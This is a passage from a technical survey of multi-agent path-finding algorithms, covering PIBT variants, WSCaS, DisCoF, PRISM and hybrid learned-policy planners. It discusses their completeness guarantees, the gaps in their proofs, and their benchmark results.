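In the second step, both agents need vertex 3, and A gets it. A then pushes B from 4 back to 5. When A pushes again, B has nowhere to go and reports failure, so A stays at 4. Both priorities rise by one at every step, so A keeps the higher priority and neither agent moves again. If B has priority instead, it stops at 2 with A trapped at 1.

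Okumura et al. tested PIBT on benchmark maps, almost none of which met the ring condition, and required all agents to be at their goals at the same time. On a game map of 13,214 cells with up to 1,000 agents, PIBT failed on 204 of 2,500 instances, compared with 473 for prioritised planning. On a cluttered grid of 819 cells with up to 400 agents, PIBT failed on 674 of about 1,000 instances, compared with 590 for prioritised planning. Every PIBT failure reached the step limit, because PIBT cannot detect that it is stuck.

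A version called PIBT+ passes unfinished instances to a second planner, Push and Swap. It had no failures on the game map. On the cluttered grid, it failed on 102 instances because Push and Swap is itself incomplete, and its solutions were much longer in crowded cases. Using a complete second planner instead would make the combination complete on undirected maps, where PIBT's moves cannot make a solvable instance unsolvable. LaCAM needs no second planner because it runs PIBT inside a complete search.

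### Letting agents out of dead ends

PIBT can deadlock in a warehouse's dead ends when an agent trying to leave meets one trying to enter. One remedy is to temporarily give the leaving agent the highest priority, so that it can push the other back out.

Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2019) tried this on a 30 × 30 map with dead ends and up to 500 agents, in a short Japanese paper, *暫定的優先順位増加による複数エージェント経路計画アルゴリズムの拡張*. Their results suggested that it could handle situations where PIBT got stuck, but they left a proof of reachability to future work.

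Fujitani and colleagues proved a guarantee for a similar method on maps that consist of a biconnected main area with tree-shaped dead ends attached. It has several conditions:

- There are fewer agents than vertices in the main area.
- No task has its pickup and delivery points in the same tree.
- An agent enters a tree only if its destination is there, and leaves before starting a task with a pickup point in that tree.
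- Inside a tree, it keeps to the shortest path.

An agent that has finished in a tree can always push its way out to the main area. An agent on its way in may have to retreat, but with finitely many tasks this can happen only finitely often, so every task eventually gets done. The proof does not bound how long this takes.

Retreating all the way to the main area wastes time, so an improved version lets an agent wait in a side branch. Fujitani and colleagues tested both versions against Token Passing on four layouts, with 50 tasks and 5 to 40 agents. The basic version was slower than Token Passing on a layout with deep trees and many delivery points, where agents often had to retreat a long way. The improved version was faster than Token Passing on all four.

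The corridor with the pocket still does not qualify, because it has no main area. The method can also deadlock if a narrow passage joins two areas with loops, as in the triangles joined by an edge.

### Moving without a common clock

Under PIBT, if an agent is late leaving a vertex, the vertex is still occupied when the next agent arrives. Causal-PIBT, by Okumura and colleagues, replaces the common clock with rules about the order of events. A moving agent occupies both its old vertex and its new one until it has fully arrived, so agents that fill every vertex of a ring cannot rotate around it.

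Agents that push one another form a tree of requests, with the highest-priority agent at its root, and they pass along a list of the vertices already searched. If the requests form a cycle, an agent finds its requested vertex on the list and withdraws its request, which breaks the deadlock. When a branch reaches an empty vertex, the agents along it move forward one after another, starting with the agent next to that vertex.

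Each agent is still guaranteed to reach its goal eventually on biconnected maps with at least one empty vertex. There is no bound on how long this takes, because a move in the model can take any finite time. The model also does not include communication delays.

Okumura and colleagues simulated agents whose moves failed at random. On one small map, agents that requested their next vertex without inheritance never all reached their goals in 100 runs without delays, but they did in 51 of 100 runs with the heaviest delays. Random delays presumably broke up some standoffs. Causal-PIBT succeeded in every run, even on maps that were not biconnected. Agents that followed a central plan in a fixed visiting order were more efficient when there were few agents and delays, but Causal-PIBT did better when either increased.

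Zhou and colleagues consider agents with different speeds that are known in advance. Their planner, LSRP, lets an agent wait until the one it has pushed is out of the way, and stores the planned move for later. If every two adjacent vertices lie on a ring of more than $n+1$ vertices, each agent visits its goal within

$$\mathrm{diam}(G) \times n^2 \times D_{\max},$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the longest time any agent takes to cross an edge. The extra factor of $n$ arises because up to $n$ agents may have to move one after another before the top agent gets one step closer. The long ring ensures that there is an empty vertex on it, whatever the other agents do.

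A variant with a special manoeuvre for swapping two agents was faster and handled up to 1,000 agents within 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues caution that their proof may not cover this variant, because an agent that has to swap does not always head for the vertex nearest its goal. Both versions handled about ten times as many agents as prioritised planning or CCBS on some maps, but the median sum of costs was about four times as high, and the makespan about 25% longer.

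### Planning several steps

Planning one step at a time can produce needless detours. winPIBT plans over a window of several steps, while the agent with the highest priority still gets through. Okumura, Tamura and Défago prove reachability under the same ring condition, but the bound on the number of steps no longer holds. In their simulations, a well-chosen window usually shortened paths and reduced livelock.

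*Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) also uses paths of several steps. When an agent cannot find a path, it asks an agent that pushed it to choose a new one. The paper proves that the search never tries the same combination of paths twice. If each agent may fail at most $R$ times, the search tries at most on the order of $nRK^w$ combinations, where $w$ is the path length and $K$ the number of moves available at each step, whereas an exhaustive search could try $K^{wn}$. This limits the computing time but does not guarantee that any agent arrives.

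Robots that must turn before driving in another direction pose a further problem. The proof for PIBT relies on a vertex being free one step after the robot there agrees to leave. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that the robot may still be there because it has to turn first.

Yukhnevich and Andreychuk (2025), in *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations*, solve this with EPIBT, a planner that chooses short sequences of turns, moves and waits. The top agent can always choose three actions of which only the last is a move. The agent in its way then has two steps to turn before it has to leave, and so does every agent further along the chain. They prove that, on maps that meet the ring condition, the top agent gets one cell closer to its goal within three steps. With PIBT's rising priorities, every agent therefore visits its goal within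 three times PIBT's bound.

The tested version, however, ranks agents by their distance to the goal, so this guarantee does not apply to it. The experiments used five maps from the League of Robot Runners, with up to 10,000 robots that received a new goal whenever they arrived. EPIBT completed more trips than PIBT and Causal-PIBT on all five maps and needed less than 0.1 seconds per step. Sequences of three actions usually worked best. Longer sequences are more likely to collide with two agents at once, and EPIBT rejects any sequence that does.

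The competition allows a full second per step, so Yukhnevich and Andreychuk also built an anytime version, which finds a valid plan almost immediately and spends the remaining time improving it. It repeatedly picks a random agent, gives it top priority, replans, and keeps the result if the overall score improves. With routes weighted to steer agents away from congestion, this version beat the winners of both previous competitions on three of the five maps and in most tests on the other two. The proof does not cover these improvements, because a change that raises the overall score can hold back the agent whose turn it is to advance.

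## Can agents with short-range messages find and undo a deadlock?

PIBT gets every agent to its goal at some point, but agents may then push one another off their goals. Wang and Rubenstein's planner, WSCaS (Walk, Stop, Count, and Swap), brings all agents to their goals and keeps them there, using messages that travel only a few cells. However, it needs wider passages than PIBT.

An agent starts out knowing the map, its own start and its own goal, but not how many other agents there are. It finds a shortest path with A* and, like an agent under MAPP, never searches for another. As it walks, it exchanges messages with the agents nearby and sorts the traffic ahead into one of five types:

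| Type | Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next vertex is empty, and no rival has precedence | Walks |
| 1 | The next vertex is empty, but a rival with precedence wants it | Waits |
| 2 | The agent ahead wants to come the other way, or has parked at its goal | Trades places with it |
| 3 | The agent is in a queue that does not close into a ring | Waits |
| 4 | The agent is in a ring of waiting agents | Helps to choose one agent, which travels backwards round the ring |

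Precedence depends only on the positions of the competing agents, so they always agree on who goes first. An agent can recognise the first three types from its neighbours. Types 3 and 4 look the same at close range, and the agents tell them apart by counting.

### Trading places

Two agents may not swap across an edge in a single step. WSCaS borrows a manoeuvre from Yu (2018), in *Constant-Factor Time-Optimal Multi-Robot Routing on High-Dimensional Grids*, which swaps two neighbours inside a block of six cells. The block has two rows of three cells and forms a figure-eight, two squares with a shared side. Suppose A and B have to trade places while C, D, E and F fill the rest:

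| Step | Upper row | Lower row | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A B C | D E F | |
| 1 | D A C | E B F | The left square turns clockwise |
| 2 | D B A | E F C | The right square turns clockwise |
| 3 | B A C | D E F | The outer ring of six turns anticlockwise |

Only A and B have changed places. The manoeuvre also works if some cells are empty, but it doesn't need empty cells as long as the rules let a full ring rotate. A similar three-step sequence swaps the middle pair, B and E. Swapping a pair at a short end, such as A and D, takes at least five steps.

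Wang and Rubenstein call a grid swappable if every edge lies in a figure-eight block. Roughly, this means that every passage is wide enough for two agents side by side. On a connected swappable grid, any two neighbours can trade places without disturbing any other agent. Repeated swaps can produce any arrangement, so every instance has a solution and the planner never has to report failure. Every swappable grid also meets PIBT's ring condition, because each edge of a figure-eight lies on a ring.

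Two swaps must not use the same cell at the same time, and no central planner enforces this. The two agents that need to swap use a shared rule to number the candidate blocks and pick one, then broadcast their choice. They may start only if the block overlaps neither a swap already under way nor a proposed block with a lower number. Otherwise they propose again at the next step. Once they have the block, they tell the other agents in it to join the swap.

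### Counting round a ring

Each agent broadcasts a count. An agent that blocks nobody sets its count to 0, and an agent that blocks another sets its count to one more than the other's. In a queue, the last agent has 0, the one ahead of it has 1, and so on to the front, so no count can exceed the number of vertices, $|V|$. In a ring, every agent's count depends on the one behind it, so all the counts keep growing, and an agent whose count passes $|V|$ can detect that it is in a ring. The number of agents would be a tighter limit, but the agents don't have that number.

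A queue that leads into a ring doesn't cause a false alarm. No agent in the ring is waiting for an agent in the queue, so the counts in the queue stay low.

For example, number the six cells 1, 2, 3 in the upper row and 4, 5, 6 in the lower row. Agents A, B, C and D stand at 1, 2, 5 and 4, and each wants to move clockwise round the left square into a cell that another agent occupies. If each round of messages raises the counts by one, all four counts reach 7 after seven rounds, exceeding $|V| = 6$, and the agents detect the ring.

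Exactly one of them must now act, and they choose it by bidding. Each agent bids its own position, compares it with the bid of the agent behind it, and passes the higher one forward. C stands at the highest position, 5, so its bid travels through D, A and B and returns to C, which then knows that it has won. Wang and Rubenstein call the winner the Samaritan. It travels backwards round the ring, trading places with each agent in turn:

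| Event | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 5 | Cell 4 | Total distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | 4 |
| C swaps with B | A | C | B | D | 3 |
| C swaps with A | C | A | B | D | 2 |
| C swaps with D | D | A | B | C | 0 |

Every agent has moved one cell clockwise, though C went the long way round the ring. All four could have done this in one step by moving together. The parcel-sorting robots of Guo, Feng and Yu move this way, but every robot on the ring has to move at the same moment, however long the ring is. A swap needs cooperation only from the agents in six cells.

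### Why every agent arrives

LRA*, WHCA* and FAR have no quantity that is sure to fall as the agents move. WSCaS has one. Let $\ell_i$ be the distance that agent $i$ still has to go along its own path, with two special cases. If the agent is next to its goal, $\ell_i = 1$, even if a swap has pushed it off its path. While it is a Samaritan, $\ell_i$ keeps the value it had when the agent took on that role. The total $L$ is the sum of all the $\ell_i$, and each event changes it as follows:

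- A step along the path lowers $L$ by 1.
- A swap between two agents that meet head-on lowers it by 2.
- A Samaritan's swap lowers it by 1, because the other agent moves forward and the Samaritan's own value is frozen.
- A Samaritan that completes its trip is one vertex further along its path, which lowers $L$ by 1.
- A swap with a parked agent leaves $L$ unchanged, because one agent gets a step closer to its goal and the other gets a step further away.

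Agents that only help with a swap end up where they were, so $L$ never rises.

$L$ cannot stay the same for long either. Until $L$ reaches zero, either some agent can walk or swap, or all the agents still travelling are in rings or in queues behind them. In the second case, the agents in some ring detect it within $O(|V|)$ steps. Swaps with parked agents could delay progress, but each one moves the travelling agent a vertex further along its path, so their number is limited too. Let $P$ be the total length of all the agents' paths. Wang and Rubenstein prove that $L$ falls at least once every $O(P + |V|)$ steps until it reaches zero, and that it is zero only when every agent is at its goal. WSCaS is therefore complete for swappable grids.

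### Distance and time

The same bookkeeping limits how far the agents travel. Steps along a path, head-on swaps and Samaritans' swaps all lower $L$, which starts at $P$ at most, so there are at most $P$ of them altogether. Swaps with parked agents add fewer than $P$ more. A three-step swap involves at most 14 single moves, four for each square and six for the outer ring. If all the swaps took three steps, the agents would make fewer than

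$$14P + 14P = 28P$$

moves. No solution can have fewer than $P$ moves, because each path is the shortest for its agent. Longer swaps raise the factor, but it still does not depend on the number of agents or the size of the map. Wang and Rubenstein therefore state the result as a constant factor, without giving its value. The bounds for MAPP and Push and Rotate offer no such assurance, since they grow much faster than $P$.

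The bound on the makespan is far weaker, on the order of $|V| \times P$ steps. Waiting adds time but no distance, and in the worst case all agents wait for about $|V|$ steps before each small piece of progress. The shortest possible makespan may be no more than the length of the longest single path. With $n$ agents, the guarantee therefore allows a makespan on the order of $n|V|$ times the best one, or about 11 million times for 1,024 agents on a map of 11,000 vertices.

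Crowding alone does not force such delays. On grids without obstacles, Yu's central planner achieves a makespan within a constant factor of the best possible, even when a robot stands on every vertex. It can arrange many swaps in parallel because it has access to every robot's goal.

### Tests

Wang and Rubenstein first ran WSCaS on maps from *Dragon Age: Origins*. The agents could send ten messages per step, each with a range of $4\sqrt{2}$ (about 5.7) grid lengths. On two maps with very different structures, agents filled 10% to 90% of the vertices and moved between random configurations. There were 50 trials for each number of agents. Up to 50% occupancy, the total distance divided by $P$ followed almost the same curve on both maps.

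The second test used several maps of around 11,000 vertices, with 1,024 agents and 100 trials on each. The distance ratio was again about the same on every map, but the ratio of the makespan to the longest single path varied widely. It was much lower on maps where perpendicular passages seldom cross, since rings form less often there. Detecting a ring is slow on maps of this size, taking about 1,100 steps if each message raises the count by one.

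Wang and Rubenstein compared WSCaS with ORCA, the standard reactive method, using 1,024 agents in two tests, Mirror and Reverse, that are particularly hard for decentralised planners. The agents had a radius of 1 m and a top speed of 1 m/s, and the spacing between neighbouring goals varied from $2\sqrt{2}$ to $4\sqrt{2}$ times the radius. WSCaS finished every trial without a collision. ORCA did not finish at the highest densities, and in every trial some of its agents collided, coming closer than 2 m from centre to centre. Its implementation lets agents intrude slightly on one another's space to avoid deadlocks. When ORCA did finish, it produced shorter routes and took less time than WSCaS.

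ORCA is a weak baseline for completeness because it does not search for routes. The experiments did not include PIBT, which had appeared the year before, so they do not show how much extra time the stronger guarantee takes. Wang and Rubenstein believed that no earlier decentralised method guaranteed both safety and completeness without global coordination, although DisCoF, in which nearby robots plan as a group, already had a completeness proof.

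100 real robots ran the Mirror and Reverse tests on a grid of 12 × 11 cells, and then moved from a random configuration into a fixed order. They filled about three quarters of the grid, and all of them reached their goals in every test. *Decentralized Persistent Shape Formation in Large-Scale Homogeneous Robotic Swarms* (Hanlin Wang, 2021) describes each robot as a cylinder with a radius of 5 cm and a small computer on board. The robots find their positions with a virtual-reality tracking system whose base station hangs overhead, so they relied on shared equipment even though their coordination was decentralised.

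### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs rest on several conditions besides the swappable grid:

- Every agent has the same correct map.
- All agents share one clock, so that they take their steps together.
- Messages reach at least $4\sqrt{2}$ grid lengths, far enough for agents to notice that two blocks overlap.
- Every agent gets at least one message through to its neighbours in each step.
- An agent's radius is at most $\sqrt{2}/4$, or about 0.35, of a grid length, so that agents can turn corners next to one another.

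Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If a message gets through reliably only after several attempts, the agents can slow down by the same factor, which lengthens the makespan but not the distance. A wider grid spacing makes up for imprecise movement but leaves room for fewer robots. The real robots worked without a perfectly shared clock, though the proofs do not cover that case.

Narrow passages are a harder limit. No edge in the corridor with the pocket lies in a block of six cells, so A and B can't swap there. Even a single doorway one cell wide makes a whole map fail the condition. If all the starts and goals lie in one connected swappable part of the map, the agents can plan on that part alone. Otherwise someone has to widen the doorway. Wang and Rubenstein left deadlocks in narrow passages to future work.

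### Later work

Causal-PIBT does not need a shared clock, but it guarantees only reachability. Okumura and colleagues list WSCaS among the methods that force agents to synchronise, and warn that unexpected delays slow down the whole system under such methods.

The swap also works on grids that aren't square. *Coordinating the Motion of Labeled Discs with Optimality Guarantees under Extreme Density* (2018) performs it on triangular grids with a central planner, and Wang and Rubenstein hoped to extend WSCaS to hexagonal ones.

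PRISM, Lee and colleagues' planner, is also meant for narrow passages. Agents that can communicate, directly or through others, form a network, and one of them runs a version of CBS for them all. In the corridor, A and B would plan together once they were in range, and CBS would send one of them into the pocket. When two agents lose contact, each may keep a record of the other's task and constraints until their paths should no longer conflict. A moving agent remembers a resting one until its own task ends, so that it doesn't go back and forth forever between two parked agents that it can only see one at a time. Resting agents step aside when necessary and then return.

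The proof still assumes a known map and perfect communication, and it is less rigorous than the one for WSCaS. An agent may shuttle between two networks because its records expire too early. Lee and colleagues argue that the shuttling ends because the other agents keep working until they finish their tasks and come to rest. This argument does not cover the case where all the agents are shuttling, and the proof has no quantity like $L$ to rule that case out.

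PRISM also inherits the running time of CBS. In a maze with narrow passages, with 10 agents and two minutes per run, PRISM solved instances with up to 215 tasks and TPTS, the token-passing method with task swaps, up to 85. With 20 agents and 40 tasks in the same maze, the better version of PRISM solved 44% of the instances and TPTS solved 12%. But in an open warehouse with 10 agents, TPTS solved instances with up to 1,000 tasks and PRISM up to 495.

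In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots follow a learned policy and use a complete planner only when they get stuck. When a robot detects a deadlock, it and the robots within its sensing radius run the planner, Push and Rotate, on a small grid around them. This resolves the deadlock in polynomial time if the local instance is solvable and every connected part of the grid has at least two empty cells. The guarantee covers only that local instance, so it does not by itself prevent the same robots from getting stuck again later. A long ring of blocked robots may also extend beyond the grid, in which case the planner handles only part of it.

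Narrow passages matter much less if the goals are interchangeable, as when a swarm has to form a shape and any robot can fill any place. Two robots that meet head-on can then swap goals instead of places. In Hanlin Wang's shape-formation algorithm, robots within range swap goals whenever this shortens their combined journey. *Decentralized Unlabeled Multi-agent Pathfinding Via Target And Priority Swapping* (2024) combines swaps of goals and priorities with rule-based planning, and proves that every goal is reached by some agent. If A and B were in range of each other in the corridor, they could swap goals at the start and would not need to move, even without the pocket. A warehouse robot carrying a particular parcel to a particular station cannot swap goals in this way.

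## Does planning in groups restore completeness?

Under WSCaS, two agents trade places where they meet, which takes a block of six cells. In a narrow passage, they may have to back up a long way before one can get past the other. Several planners deal with this by planning in groups. Each agent plans alone until it runs into trouble, and then the agents in contact share what they know and solve the problem together.

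A group has information that its members lack individually, but it still has no information about agents out of range. Its members may also run into the same problem again after the group breaks up. Completeness therefore depends largely on when a group grows and when it is allowed to break up.

### DisCoF

*DisCoF* (Zhang, Kim and Fainekos, 2016), first presented in 2014, assumes that each agent knows the map and can communicate with agents up to a few steps away. Agents relay messages, so any chain of neighbours forms one network. This includes a ring of waiting agents, however long it is.

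Every agent sets out on a shortest path. The agents in a network compare their next few steps, up to a fixed horizon. If two of them are about to collide, they look for a short joint plan that avoids all collisions within the horizon and reduces the agents' total distance to their goals. If they find none, they include more agents from the network.

To measure progress, write $d_i(v)$ for the distance from vertex $v$ to agent $i$'s goal, $x_i$ for the agent's position, and $q_i$ for the vertex where the new plan would take it. The plan must satisfy

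$$\sum_i d_i(q_i) < \sum_i \bigl(d_i(x_i) + \gamma_i\bigr).$$

The contribution value $\gamma_i$ is zero unless the agent is still carrying out an earlier plan, in which case $d_i(x_i)+\gamma_i$ is the distance it will have left when that plan ends. This correction ensures that the total falls with every new plan. Otherwise, an agent interrupted mid-detour by another conflict could count the way back as progress and then make the same detour again.

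In the corridor with the pocket, suppose that the agents can communicate up to two steps apart and plan two steps ahead. A and B make contact at vertices 2 and 4, with three steps left each, so a plan has to bring their total remaining distance below 6. No one-step plan works, because whichever agent enters vertex 3 would have to swap with the other next. A two-step plan works if A goes through 3 into the pocket while B waits at 4 and then enters 3. A then has three steps left and B has two, and both can reach their goals.

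The agents could also choose a plan that leaves A at 3 and B at 4, again with a total of 5. But the total can't fall below 5 unless one agent passes the other, so the next plan has to use the pocket.

The ten-vertex corridor is harder. A and B meet at 5 and 6, each with five steps left, and they need four steps to reach the pocket and get one agent past the other. With a horizon of two steps, no plan lowers the total number of steps left. DisCoF agents treat this as a sign of possible livelock, although a longer horizon would have been enough here.

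The whole network then forms a coupling group. Its members move to their goals one at a time, using the operations of Push and Rotate. Another operation, pull, makes the rest follow the moving agent so that the group stays in contact. If the group is about to collide with other agents, they join it. In the worst case, every agent on the map joins one group, which has as much information as a central planner.

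Push and Rotate also has to move agents in a particular order, which depends on the number of blanks. A group counts only the blanks it can see, so its count never exceeds the true number. Any agent it assigns to a region would therefore also belong there under the full count. Agents it can't yet assign to a region go last until the group grows.

Zhang and colleagues state that DisCoF is complete for instances with at least two blanks in each connected part of the map. The corridor with the pocket meets this condition with up to four agents. Some instances that meet it have no solution, such as the corridor with four agents in which A and B have to trade places. The agents can't check the condition before they start because none knows how many others there are.

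The proof is only a sketch. It combines the completeness of Push and Rotate with the claims that a group never loses contact and that its partial priorities never contradict the true ones. It gives no bound on time, and the paper contains no experiments.

Zhang and colleagues believed theirs was the first completeness guarantee for agents with limited sensing and communication, but Scobee (2012) had already described Push-Swap-Wait, a decentralised planner for confined spaces, as complete. Push-Swap-Wait builds on Push and Swap and appeared a year before *Push and Rotate* exposed the faults in that algorithm's proof, so its completeness claim may need the same repairs. Okumura and colleagues class DisCoF as a decentralised variant of Push and Swap too.

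### Letting a group dissolve

A DisCoF group releases a member only when that member reaches its goal. In the ten-vertex corridor, if A goes first, it pushes B back to vertex 10 and can't get past. The two return to the pocket to swap places, and A then goes to vertex 10 with B following. Only then can B go to its own goal, even though it was one step away when it had passed A in the pocket and reached vertex 2.

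*DisCoF+* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) allows a group to dissolve as soon as its members' total remaining distance, counting contribution values as before, is lower than when the group formed. In the example, the total is 10 when the group forms and 9 when A is in the pocket and B is at 2, so the group dissolves at that point and both agents go straight to their goals.

This rule prevents a group from breaking up and re-forming in the same place forever, because each round must lower the total. But the proof does not cover the case where groups merge and the agents start counting from new positions.

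DisCoF+ also removes the need for a common clock. Only agents in the same network have to synchronise, each waiting until the others have finished their moves.

Kim and colleagues compared DisCoF+ with DisCoF using 30 agents on 20 × 20 grids, with 100 random instances at each obstacle density. With obstacles on 5% of the cells, DisCoF+ took an average of 64 steps and DisCoF took 352. With obstacles on 20%, the averages were 176 and 954. Computing time was about the same on the emptier grids, but on the densest ones DisCoF+ took 52 seconds and DisCoF took 26, because dissolved groups often had to form again. In a separate simulation of 30 wheeled robots, a central program supplied positions and relayed messages, so that test was not fully distributed.

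### PRISM: records of absent agents

PRISM lets agents separate whenever their paths diverge, and relies on the records they keep of each other, which Lee and colleagues call "info packets". A packet contains the absent agent's task and the bans that CBS had placed on that agent. An ordinary path search can reconstruct the agent's route from the task and bans.

In later searches, the packet acts as a virtual agent that can't change its path. If a member of the network collides with it, CBS creates only one child node, which places a ban on the real agent. A packet normally expires at the time of the last ban that either agent had placed on the other.

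Packets about resting agents last until the moving agent finishes its task, and the search treats those agents as fixed obstacles. If one resting agent blocks the direct route and another blocks the detour, then when the moving agent reaches the second, the search no longer finds a free way round and makes the second agent step aside.

Lee and colleagues compared PRISM with CBS on a 64 × 64 grid with obstacles on a fifth of the cells and a planning limit of 100 minutes. When agents could communicate only within an area four cells across, PRISM handled 3.4 times as many agents as CBS because smaller groups are easier to plan for, though its plans were slightly less efficient. When all agents were in range of each other, PRISM was identical to CBS.

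Against TPTS, the version of token passing with task swaps, the results depended on the map and the number of agents. The table shows the most tasks each planner solved within two minutes, with PRISM's agents communicating by line of sight:

| Map | Agents | PRISM | TPTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game map | 10 | 180 | 130 |
| Game map | 30 | 90 | 55 |
| Small rooms | 10 | 325 | 265 |
| Small rooms | 20 | 150 | 210 |
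| Warehouse | 30 | 315 | 255 |

TPTS had unrestricted communication in these tests, but many of the instances were not well-formed, so its guarantee did not apply. Lee and colleagues attributed every PRISM failure to a lack of time, reasoning that PRISM is complete. But a run in which agents moved back and forth forever would also have reached the time limit, so the results can't confirm the completeness proof.

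### Gaps in PRISM's proof

The proof derives the solvability of the tasks from the assumption that every agent has its own start and goal. That assumption isn't sufficient, so solvability has to be assumed separately. In the corridor without the pocket, for example, A can't end at 4 with B at 2, although their starts and goals are four different vertices.

Packets can rule out every solution, contrary to another claim in the proof. The proof relies on an agent being able to wait until a ban has passed or find another path, but the absent agent's route may run through the place where the other is waiting. In the ten-vertex corridor, suppose B stands at 6 with goal 2, and a third agent brings it a packet in which A walks straight from 1 to 10. A passes the pocket after two steps, and B needs three to reach vertex 3. B can only retreat to 10, where A's route ends. Because A's route is fixed,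 the search fails, as prioritised planning does in the shorter corridor. The instance is solvable, since A could wait in the pocket until B has passed.

PRISM's pseudocode has no step for handling a failed search. The agents may still recover when A comes into range, because CBS can then replan for both. The guarantee therefore depends on agents coming within range of each other.

For resting agents, the proof relies on the moving agent checking that it has another route before it stores a lasting packet, but the pseudocode doesn't include this check. Even if it did, the agent could only check for obstacles it knows about, and a second resting agent it doesn't know about might be standing on the other route.

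Lee and colleagues finally argue that agents whose conflict remains unresolved eventually join the same network. Their assumption about communication ensures that agents can talk before they collide, but not that they ever get close enough to talk, because a packet can turn one of them back first. It also doesn't keep them together long enough to finish what they planned, which the pull operation does in DisCoF. PRISM may well resolve most deadlocks in practice, but the proof does not establish completeness for all solvable instances.

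### DMAPP and DiMPP

DMAPP, from 2015, distributes prioritised planning among the agents. Each agent finds its own path, then the agents agree on priorities and restructure their plans in that order. DMAPP can fail on solvable instances. Its successor, DiMPP, solved more of the benchmark instances, and on large ones it was orders of magnitude faster than some central planners.

DiMPP's developers call it complete, but their summary of the result doesn't specify which instances the claim covers or what communication it requires. The claim can't hold for agents that see only one vertex ahead and exchange no messages, since no memoryless rules let such agents solve the corridor from every start. If messages can reach every agent, completeness is possible in principle, because the agents can together reconstruct what a central planner knows. DiMPP's achievement would then be distributing the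 computation, though the agents would still have to share their information. DiMPP solves more instances than DMAPP, which is consistent with completeness but isn't evidence for it.

### Learned policies that call a solver

Developers usually train a learned policy, typically a neural network, by trial and error, with rewards for reaching goals and penalties for collisions. The policy reacts quickly, but training doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach their goals, so some recent systems keep a conventional planner as a backup.

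*PC2P* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds its planner around a policy that also learns which neighbours to communicate with. An agent counts as deadlocked if it has not reached its goal and, over its last four positions, has either stood still or moved back and forth between two cells. If all of a deadlocked agent's neighbours are also deadlocked or have arrived, the system takes a small section of the map around them, gives each agent a temporary goal within it, and calls ODrM*, a central planner that searches jointly only for agents whose paths interact.

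Li and colleagues tested the planner on random grids with obstacles on 30% of the cells. With 384 agents on 120 × 120 cells, it solved 91% of instances, or 82% without the reserve planner, while the best of the other learned planners solved 52%. With 512 agents, it solved 56% with the reserve planner and 42% without it. Those 512 agents filled only about 5% of the free cells, so the method is far from complete even when agents are fairly sparse.

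One reason may be that the deadlock test misses longer cycles. On the ring of eight vertices, the two agents under LRA* repeat their positions every six steps, so the test would never count them as deadlocked.

The robots in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* have a broader test. Each robot follows a list of waypoints along a shortest path, and the alarm goes off if:

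- the robot and a neighbour have both slowed down, and the neighbour is making no progress;
- the robot has passed no waypoint for a set time;
- two robots are about to collide, and each is the other's most urgent threat.

The second condition can also detect livelocks of any length. Nearby robots then use their next waypoints as temporary goals for Push and Rotate, and the learned policy steers them along the resulting paths.

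The simulations had four, six or eight robots, which started on both sides of a bottleneck and had to swap sides. At a doorway, the policy succeeded in 16% to 48% of runs alone and in 95% to 100% with the reserve planner. In a corridor five metres long, the policy alone succeeded in 9% of runs with four robots and in none with six or eight, but with the reserve planner it succeeded in every run. The reported number of runs is 100 per setting, which would give whole percentages rather than figures such as 15.63%, so some runs are probably missing from the count.

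### Does clearing one deadlock prevent the next?

If the local instance is solvable and has two blanks in each connected part, the hybrid framework's theorem guarantees that every robot involved passes at least one more waypoint in finite time.

This suggests a limit on how often the robots can get stuck, although the paper does not draw that conclusion. A robot never has to pass a waypoint twice, even if others later push it back, and the lists are finite. If the conditions held at every alarm, there could therefore be no more deadlocks than waypoints in total. Robots that have already arrived need separate treatment, because they have no waypoints left to pass.

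But the conditions may not hold. In the ten-vertex corridor, A and B stand at 5 and 6. A grid that extends one cell beyond them covers vertices 4 to 7. It has two blanks but leaves out the pocket, so the robots can't trade places there. The planner finds no solution, the learned policy stays in control, and the robots remain stuck. The grid would have to extend three cells beyond them to include enough room to trade places. DisCoF doesn't have this limit because a coupling group can use the whole map.

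The proof also assumes that the learned policy follows its waypoints closely enough to reach each temporary goal. The paper justifies this by the robots' limited speed, but limited speed does not guarantee that a robot reaches its goal. The combined system sometimes fails at the doorway.

The appendix's own proof for Push and Rotate is also wrong, because it never lets an agent leave its goal after arriving. In the five-vertex corridor with the pocket, suppose A must go from 1 to 3 and B from 5 to 1. If A goes first, it settles at the junction and B can never pass. The published Push and Rotate avoids this by moving settled agents and bringing them back, so the theorem must rely on that version.

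A local solver can be complete for its subproblem without ensuring that the whole instance is solved. *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) proves that each of its local solvers is complete for its own subproblem. One of them plans for a single agent around the reserved paths of the others. In the corridor with the pocket, if A has reserved the direct route, this solver correctly finds that B has no path, so B remains stuck.

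A learned policy can also be put inside a search that is complete for the whole instance, as *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) does with LaCAM. The search needs a small, fast network, whose less accurate predictions can lead to deadlocks and livelocks. Sampling moves according to the network's preferences makes these rarer but produces worse paths. The system therefore detects them by looking for agents away from their goals that have the same position and neighbours as in an earlier configuration.

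Bad predictions slow LaCAM's search down, but the search stays complete as long as the policy only affects the order in which it tries configurations. It still gets to every configuration the agents can reach. However, the search requires one computer to know the positions of all the agents, and a group of robots with short-range contact can't meet that requirement unless the group includes every agent.

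## Can planning only a few steps ahead be complete?

WHCA* can repeat one cycle of moves forever because it keeps no record of where the agents have been. Whenever the same configuration and priorities recur, it makes the same choice. Recent planners with short horizons keep such a record. WinC-MAPF raises the heuristic value of configurations that the agents have already visited, while planners based on LaCAM keep track of which next moves they have tried from each configuration.

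### One agent that learns from its own steps

The idea of raising estimates comes from planning for a single agent that must move before it has time to find a whole path. In Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), which Korf published in 1990, the agent keeps an estimate $h(s)$ of the distance from each vertex $s$ to the goal. It moves to the neighbour $s'$ with the smallest $c(s,s') + h(s')$, where $c$ is the cost of the step, and sets $h(s)$ to that sum as it leaves.

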